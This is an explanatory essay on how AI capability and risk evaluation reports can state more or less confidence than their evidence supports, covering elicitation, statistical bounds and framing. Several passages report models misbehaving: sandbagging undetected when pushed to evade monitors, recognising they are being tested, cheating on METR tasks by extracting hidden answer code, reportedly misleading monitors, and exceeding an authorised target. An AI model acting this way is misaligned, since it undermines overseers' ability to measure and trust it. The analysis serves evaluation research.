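# How wording, caveats and pressure change the confidence placed in AI capability and risk evaluations

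## What do AI evaluation reports claim, and where can their confidence go wrong?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected computer network. Many publish the results when they release a model, along with a judgement of what the results mean. The results can run to more than two hundred pages, but the judgement is often a few words long: the risk is "very low", the model "does not reach" a dangerous level, or the company "cannot rule out" that it does. Even when the company is right about its model, those few words may express more or less confidence than the tests support, and readers may come away with a different level of confidence again.

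### The tests and the documents

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a plausible path to harm, so an impressive skill alone does not qualify. The useful comparison is therefore between what a person could do with the model and what the same person could already do without it.

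Some tests measure tasks much closer to the actual harm than others do. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Musheno also cites a trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory, where access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure. A company could truthfully report either result as a measure of biological capability, and readers would form quite different impressions depending on which one it chose.

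Companies publish such results, along with safety judgements, in a system card (also called a model card or model report) released with the model. Government AI safety institutes publish results too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes little consistency in how much detail these documents contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the danger level they relate to, then describes the company's safeguards. The blogger thezvi, who reviews such documents at length, reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google issued a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report for its Gemini 4 model.

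A risk report is a longer document that argues that the risk from a company's models is at a stated level. Anthropic wrote a pilot version in 2025, arguing that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside organisation that assesses AI models, checked that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR has since written its own risk report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

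Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a series of numbered claims and grades each one. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, and Anthropic grades two of them "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can together make a strong case, but its strength depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason.

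### Thresholds, and what hangs on them

A threshold is a capability level at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anthropic uses different labels, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

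What a company may do next depends on these labels. OpenAI's policy is to withhold a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, which must stop if the company has not yet specified adequate ones. If the rating is too low, a dangerous model is released with weak safeguards. A rating that is too high also does harm, because strict safeguards can block legitimate work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on its GPT-6.2 models, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

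### Why ruling out is harder than showing

Ruling out a capability means concluding from evidence that a model has not reached a threshold. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it can do at least that much. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, the testers may not have brought it out, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, can completely change a test result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On its first test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and organises the work. With it, the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when it could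 try several times. A report of the first test would have given the correct score but greatly understated the model's ability.

In its framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The UK's AI Security Institute expressed the same reservation in December 2026 about its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

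Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The testers had pushed the model to evade its monitors, so the result shows that it can underperform undetected, but not whether it would do so unasked.

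Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. That is probably right in principle, but a company worried about misuse only needs its testers to be better than any likely attacker at drawing out a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that current testers manage it. McCaslin and colleagues describe another way to rule out an ability, using a test that is easier than the real task. In their worked example, a company declares in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test, the level of science students without specialist training, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. The questions are much easier than laboratory work, so a model that fails them is unlikely to manage the work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill.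 A low score rules out the skill only if the test is in fact easier than the work and the testers made a real effort to get the model to do well.

A company says it "cannot rule out" a capability when its evidence does not show that the model lacks it. Taken literally, the phrase describes the evidence and does not mean that the model has the capability.

### From a score to a belief

An invented example shows how a result can change before it reaches the public. A company tests Model A, its new model, on 50 multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory experiments, using the 60% threshold just described. The model answers 28 correctly, or 56%.

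| Step | Invented wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 28 of 50 correct | Nothing yet |
| Finding | "Model A performs below novice level at laboratory troubleshooting" | The narrow margin has gone: two more correct answers would have put the model on the line |
| Judgement against a threshold | "Model A cannot give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon" | One skill now stands for a whole path to harm |
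| Headline conclusion | "Biological risk from Model A is very low" | A statement about ability has become one about risk, which also depends on users and safeguards |
| Reader's belief | "They tested it, and it can't help anyone make a weapon" | "Very low" has become "none" |

Nobody in this story lies, and a reasonable person could defend each rewording by itself. The trouble is cumulative.

Companies exercise the most discretion when deciding whether their findings mean a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then uses what the company calls "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has done so. Leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards. Some judgement is unavoidable. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Critical, for example, but no formula converts its test results into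 that rating. Infobae reports that the model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts against recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In an outside firm's tests, it exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. The 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 system card, thezvi agreed that the new model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have counted as reaching it, and called such assessments "a function of vibes". That description is unfair given how much testing was done, but the question is a good one, because a reader who does not know what result would have changed the verdict cannot tell how much the actual result contributed to it.

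Some reports put the evidence next to the headline conclusion, so readers can see the inference and disagree with it. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that the models do not reach Critical, and directly afterwards reports that in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Other headlines lose a qualification. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines OpenAI's older GPT-4o card, where the overall label was "Medium", although persuasion tests put the voice mode at low risk and text only "marginally" into medium. Samadi suggests that the category reaches more readers than the word "marginally" does. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the document, and Samadi did not measure what readers took from it.

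### Warranted, stated and received confidence

Warranted confidence is how much confidence in a conclusion the evidence justifies. Stated confidence is how much the report's wording expresses, and received confidence is how much a reader has after reading it. In the invented case, 28 correct answers warrant some confidence that Model A lacks one skill, the company states that a whole category of risk is very low, and the reader ends up nearly certain that there is no such risk.

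Drift is a gap between any of these, or a change in one of them that no new evidence explains. It can happen even when the wording stays the same. OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argued that such tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean alignment has gotten worse. If so, a company that repeats last year's claim because the score hasn't changed is overstating its case.

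Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is an example of stated confidence exceeding the evidence. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low, based on evidence that included a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed given only the evidence in that report. METR accepted the conclusion in May because further evidence had arrived, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key domain. On METR's account, Anthropic's confidence was too high when it published the report, even though later evidence supported the conclusion.

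Claims can also become more alarming as they are repeated. In November 2026 the news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of which had reportedly concealed their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one commentator's response that "the cognitive nuclear bomb is nigh". Accounts of difficult tests do not support that conclusion, though the sources may well have described real and serious problems.

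A large change in confidence is not drift if new evidence explains it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased, citing evaluations from the preceding days and the views of experts. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes later results in which the model found several flaws in a hardened operating system and chained them together to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and by the release on 3 September it had added stricter isolation and monitoring. OpenAI had specific results to explain this large change in its stated confidence over four weeks, but an outsider can judge whether the change was the right size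 only by comparing the full results with OpenAI's definition of Critical.

### Pressures on the judgement

Several pressures can make a report more or less confident than its evidence warrants. Companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that testers short of time make more errors and misjudgements. Companies also face financial pressure. Employees told Axios that they feared leaders would put profit ahead of safety, and IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price on the day the story appeared. Democratic lawmakers responded to the story by calling for oversight, which gives a company a political reason to care how alarming its next report sounds. Legal exposure is growing too, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it published a framework aligning its practices with California's Transparency in Frontier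 AI Act and the EU's code of practice. A company that expects regulators to read its reports may hedge even where its evidence is firm.

Companies also want their models to look safe, powerful, or both. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a company can make a model seem less dangerous by publishing only results obtained with safeguards switched on, and that in ordinary performance tests some companies have made their models look better by comparing them with rivals' outdated scores. Finally, tests can become too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to solve, and Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Once models pass a test every time, companies can no longer use failure on it to rule out a capability, and have to base their verdicts on less direct evidence.

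## How much confidence can a test result support, and how does framing change it?

When a model fails every attempt at a dangerous-capability test, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a model tries one kind of task 50 times and never succeeds. A model with no ability to do the task would produce that result, but a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would also produce it about 60% of the time.

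### What a run of failures shows

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent (the outcome of one has no bearing on the others), it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 50 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 5.8%. A model with any higher success rate would fail all 50 less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut called the "rule of three".

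| Trials, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 5.8% bound is easy to misread as the most likely success rate, or as meaning that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 5.8%. Calculating that chance also requires a view of how plausible each rate was before the test. A reader who initially treated every rate as equally likely would get nearly the same bound, 5.7%, but a reader who already had good reason to think the model could do the task should get a higher one.

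Whether 5.8% is low enough depends on who might misuse the model. At that rate, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can try a computer exploit in seconds will readily make 50 attempts, but 50 attempts at a laboratory procedure could take years.

Medical researchers faced the problem of interpreting zero observed events long before AI testers did. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. Eypasch and colleagues later urged their field to publish upper bounds on the risk of complications that had not yet occurred. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the same kind of bound for tests of whether a model produces harmful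 text. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand times would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. The largest test set in that review, with 2,100 prompts, is also too small to catch such a model reliably.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal procedure for capability tests. The procedure starts from a safety threshold p₀, a success rate that the model must stay below. The tester provisionally assumes that the model's true rate is at least p₀, and drops that assumption only if it would make the observed number of successes very improbable. That number need not be zero, but one success in 50 attempts, rather than none, raises the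 upper bound on the true rate from 5.8% to about 9.1%.

It is important to allow for a few successes, because a test that requires a perfect record can fail models that are safe. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) considers a model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the limit of 1%. Such a model would get through 299 trials without a success only 22% of the time, so a company that insisted on a perfect run would usually fail to show that the rate was below the limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore calculate power curves, which give the chance that a test of a given size will detect that a capability is absent.

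A tester can save trials by checking after each attempt whether the results so far better fit the threshold rate or a much lower one, and stopping as soon as one clearly fits better. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing many capabilities requires more trials for each, because every additional test is another chance to give a false all-clear. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. A company testing ten capabilities would then need 528 straight failures on each to conclude that the success rate is below 1%, compared with 299 for a single capability.

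When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings used too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. That conclusion depends on the success rate they took each claim to imply. Without a stated rate, nobody can determine how many trials would have been enough, and OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical, for instance, don't give one. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes the broader criticism that companies seldom explain why their results indicate safety.

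### What the upper bound leaves out

Some published results of zero do not fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if its Gemini model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. These examples show that "zero" can have quite different meanings, but one result per developer cannot show how common these practices are.

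If a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the 300 attempts are independent, the upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. But a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail every attempt at a task that needs it. If the 30 attempts at each task always succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The correct bound will be somewhere between the two, but readers can't tell where if a report gives only "0 of 300".

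Sometimes a failure rate is reported without the number of attempts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a new test of whether a model facing an impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra in "0% of cases", with no number of attempts beside either figure. If Astra had no failures in fifty attempts, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.8%, and with none in a thousand it would be 0.3%. Either would be a big improvement on 48%, but only the larger test would provide much evidence about rare failures. Rounding can also hide a failure, since one in 250 is 0.4% and can appear in print as 0%.

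The formula also assumes that testers draw their tasks at random from the tasks that matter. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that evaluators who sample at random from a known population of tasks can estimate a model's performance across that population without knowing anything about how the model works. It also shows that testing alone generally cannot guarantee a rule-like capability, such as doing arithmetic correctly in every case, because all of the model's errors may fall in a small set of untested cases. Tests could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

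Testers have no ready-made population of dangerous tasks to sample. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a biological weapon. Testers cannot watch an amateur try to build one with AI, so they check whether a model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on other questions from the same set. The score is a much poorer guide to what the model could do in an actual attack.

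More trials do not make up for weak elicitation. The bound applies to the model together with the prompts and tools that the testers gave it. Repeating the original test of GPT-4 Turbo a thousand times would not have shown what the model could do with better tools.

If a model can tell it is being tested, a verdict about it can be wrong even when its tools stay the same. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a claim that a model is below a threshold fails when the model does better in real use than in the test by more than the gap between its test score and the threshold. For Model A, the invented model that scored 56% against a threshold of 60%, that gap was only four points. The UK's AI Security Institute advises having less confidence in such claims as test results approach the threshold.

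Test scores can also exaggerate a danger. Old software flaws may have appeared in the training data of OpenAI's models, so the company built a second version of its ExploitBench test from flaws found in the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws were harder, but a reader who saw only the 100% would still overestimate how well the model did on recent flaws.

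### A trial with two possible headlines

Reports can lead with different numbers even when everyone accepts all of them, as with the laboratory trial that Musheno cited. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without instruction, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

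The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A fair headline would be "AI gives novices no significant help with virus-making skills". It would also be true to write that the AI group did slightly worse.

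The rest of the data look different. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. A headline citing the same paper could therefore read "AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks", which would be much more alarming.

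The main outcome was chosen before anyone saw the data, but the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on it. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the tasks turned out to be far harder. At the observed rates, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the team chose the method after seeing the data, and the interval runs from a moderate handicap to a large benefit.

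Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. The first claim is a little stronger than an interval reaching 2.62 allows, though they add that their results are unsuitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, the models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

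### Three scores from one set of attempts

METR measures a model's ability at software work by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

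METR normally scores cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats at a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability at the intended work, although finding a way to cheat is itself a skill that safety testers might care about. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

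The choice of scoring rule greatly changes how capable GPT-5.6 Sol appears. In Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the low figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the high one amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's headline focuses on the model's conduct, while eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) focuses on the scoring method.

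METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, citing other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for a verdict, but it is separate from the time-horizon test. A reader who saw the verdict next to "11.3 hours" could easily think that the figure supported the verdict.

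METR also called the model's cheating "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems, because the bad behaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had found and reported incidents. But METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer such faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but if both hold, few results could settle questions about a model's character unless METR can also say what genuinely improved behaviour would look like.

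### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, on the day OpenAI released the model, reports two scores. Astra reached 62.7% with a standard harness (scaffolding) and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

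The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far above its best result in the standard one.

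OpenAI had already argued for the change in July, when Bigio and Sanders explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh after every move. Enabling the two settings, which match how OpenAI's products run, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize argues that only its standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should succeed without special help.

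Both positions are defensible, because they address different questions. The trouble began when OpenAI's announcement listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different harnesses. Sol had used the standard harness, and a footnote disclosed Astra's different set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely and that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated it without the qualification.

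On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gain of 55 points. With OpenAI's settings, the scores were 99.9% and 38.3%, a gain of about 62 points, although they come from different sets of games. Comparing Astra's score with OpenAI's settings to Sol's score on the standard harness raises the gain to 92 points. This exaggeration was unnecessary, since Astra improved greatly on any of these measures.

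Here too, the headline could lead with either the standard score or the custom-adapter score. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the standard score first. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience at the company's press briefing to "the AGI era", meaning an era of AI with general human-level ability. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that such an era had begun, and it now reports both kinds of score with labels.

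For a safety judgement, the higher score deserves more weight, since an attacker can use the better harness. The effect probably extends beyond Astra. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a model that scored about 30% under standard conditions. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the claim holds up, the 30% score was far below the limit of what Opus 5 could do.

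### The choices behind the wording

Framing choices like these are very common in evaluation reports and often go unmentioned. Both sentences in each row below are true.

| Choice | Wording that reassures | Wording that alarms |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of" or "evidence of no" | The trial found no significant benefit from AI | The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds |
| Baseline | Astra exploited recent software flaws about three times as often as Sol did at a setting not on sale | Astra exploited recent software flaws seven times as often as the Sol that customers can use |
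| Marginal or absolute risk | AI made no measurable difference to how many novices finished | Nine of 153 novices finished the core steps of making a virus |
| Safeguards on or off | The released Astra refuses to write exploits | Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits |

"No evidence of a benefit" is true of any study that fails to find one, even a tiny study, but "evidence of no benefit" requires a study that would probably have found a benefit if there were one. In the biology trial, the chance of a non-significant result was about 95% if AI had no effect and about 64% if AI doubled the odds of success. The result was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about which is true.

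In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research partly because of "the lack of public reports" of such automation. That lack is good evidence only if a company or customer that had automated a field of research would have announced it.

Correcting for multiple tests makes a claim harder to prove, whether the claim is that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use makes it harder to declare a model safe. The same kind of correction made it harder to declare a model dangerous in an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological weapons. OpenAI split the job into five parts, corrected for having run five tests, and reported no statistically significant effect. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan argued that the parts belonged to one task, and that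 adding them together showed a significant benefit for people with some expertise. Chan's objection is strong, though picking the combined measure after seeing the results would risk mistaking noise for an effect.

How large an improvement looks depends on the baseline, which is whatever a result is compared with. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists appropriate controls and baselines among the conditions for a valid assessment, but several baselines may be appropriate at once. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several scores after publishing its Astra announcement. The Next Web reports that one of them, Sol's result on recent software flaws, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell. Astra scored 39%, so the change cut its apparent improvement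 over Sol from sevenfold to a little over threefold. OpenAI told Fortune that it was looking into restoring the original number, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points anyway.

Marginal risk is what a model adds to the danger that already exists, and absolute risk is the total. OpenAI's High threshold is based on marginal risk. That makes sense for deciding whether to release one particular model, but a long series of small increases can go unnoticed. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before it. Evaluators could truthfully report each increase as small, but the chance of success would end up 2.6 times as high. Even a single increase can sound larger or smaller depending on the units. For the three core tasks in the biology trial, Hong and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.32. Since 6.6% of novices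 finished without AI, that estimate can be described as making novices "a third more likely to succeed" or as adding about two successes per hundred people.

Safeguards can change how much one model appears to improve on another, as well as each model's score. In OpenAI's test of unsafe behaviour during computer use, Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%, about a ninth as often. When an automatic system reviewed the models' actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, and most of Astra's advantage disappeared. The results with review are closer to what a customer would experience, while those without it are better evidence of how the models themselves behave.

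Tests without safeguards are usually the better guide to dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may find a way past the safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart add that access to a model without safety training can give testers an advantage over likely attackers, but only as long as nobody steals the model.

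## What do readers understand by risk words and caveats?

AI companies state most of their safety verdicts in words such as "very low" or "unlikely", and readers have to decide how large a chance those words describe. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have used similar words for decades, and researchers have found that readers interpret them very differently. Even the people who choose the words can disagree about what they mean.

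### A phrase that meant anything from 20% to 80%

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His questioner was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

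Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, even though they had worked over the text together and believed that they agreed. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had for months been agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

People with different views can easily approve the same vague phrase. A company committee that approves "very low" could be as divided as Kent's board, and nobody would know unless someone asked its members for numbers. If they were divided, the phrase would not express a single level of confidence even within the committee.

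Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. Their first version had eleven phrases, each with its own odds, but they decided that such fine distinctions went beyond what their evidence could support. The second had five bands:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
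| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Even this table has holes. An event with a 15% chance falls between the two lowest bands and has no phrase at all.

Kent left "possible" out of the table. He wanted analysts to use it only when something was neither certain nor impossible and the evidence did not justify giving any odds. He also wanted to ban phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", which hint at odds without stating them. He acknowledged that in ordinary speech "possible" often means that something has a fairly low chance, perhaps under 20% or 40%.

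When AI companies say they "cannot rule out" a danger, the literal meaning is close to Kent's restricted sense of "possible". A reader used to everyday speech may think the danger is remote, while another may hear a serious warning. Kent also warned that "possible" would stop alerting readers if analysts attached it to many things of little consequence. "Cannot rule out" could also stop alerting readers if it appears in every system card.

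Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the table. He called them the "poets" because they thought that a writer on uncertain matters could convey only a general impression, and that fixed meanings would give language a false precision. Kent disagreed, but conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully defined meaning. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other terms.

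### Two official scales

US intelligence agencies eventually adopted a fixed scale, which appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale. The IPCC recommended the version below for use in its 2007 report.

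| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | over 99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | over 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | over 66% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | under 33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | under 10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | under 1% |

US intelligence analysts would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while IPCC authors would call it "unlikely". At 40%, the analysts would say "unlikely" and the IPCC authors "about as likely as not". A policymaker who had learned one scale could therefore confidently misread an AI company's report, unless the company had explained which scale it was using.

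Neither scale suits very rare disasters. The US scale stops at 1%, and the IPCC's lowest phrase covers everything below 1%. That phrase would describe both an AI model with a one in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe and one with a one in a million chance. For a risk that could kill thousands of people, that difference matters more than any distinction the scales do make.

Wide bands also create more uncertainty when an argument has several steps. Suppose a disaster requires four independent safeguards to fail, and a company calls each failure "unlikely". On the US scale, "unlikely" means a chance of between 20% and 45%, so the chance that all four fail is between 0.16% and 4.1%. The top of that range is about 26 times the bottom, entirely because of the range of probabilities that "unlikely" covers.

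### Likelihood is different from confidence

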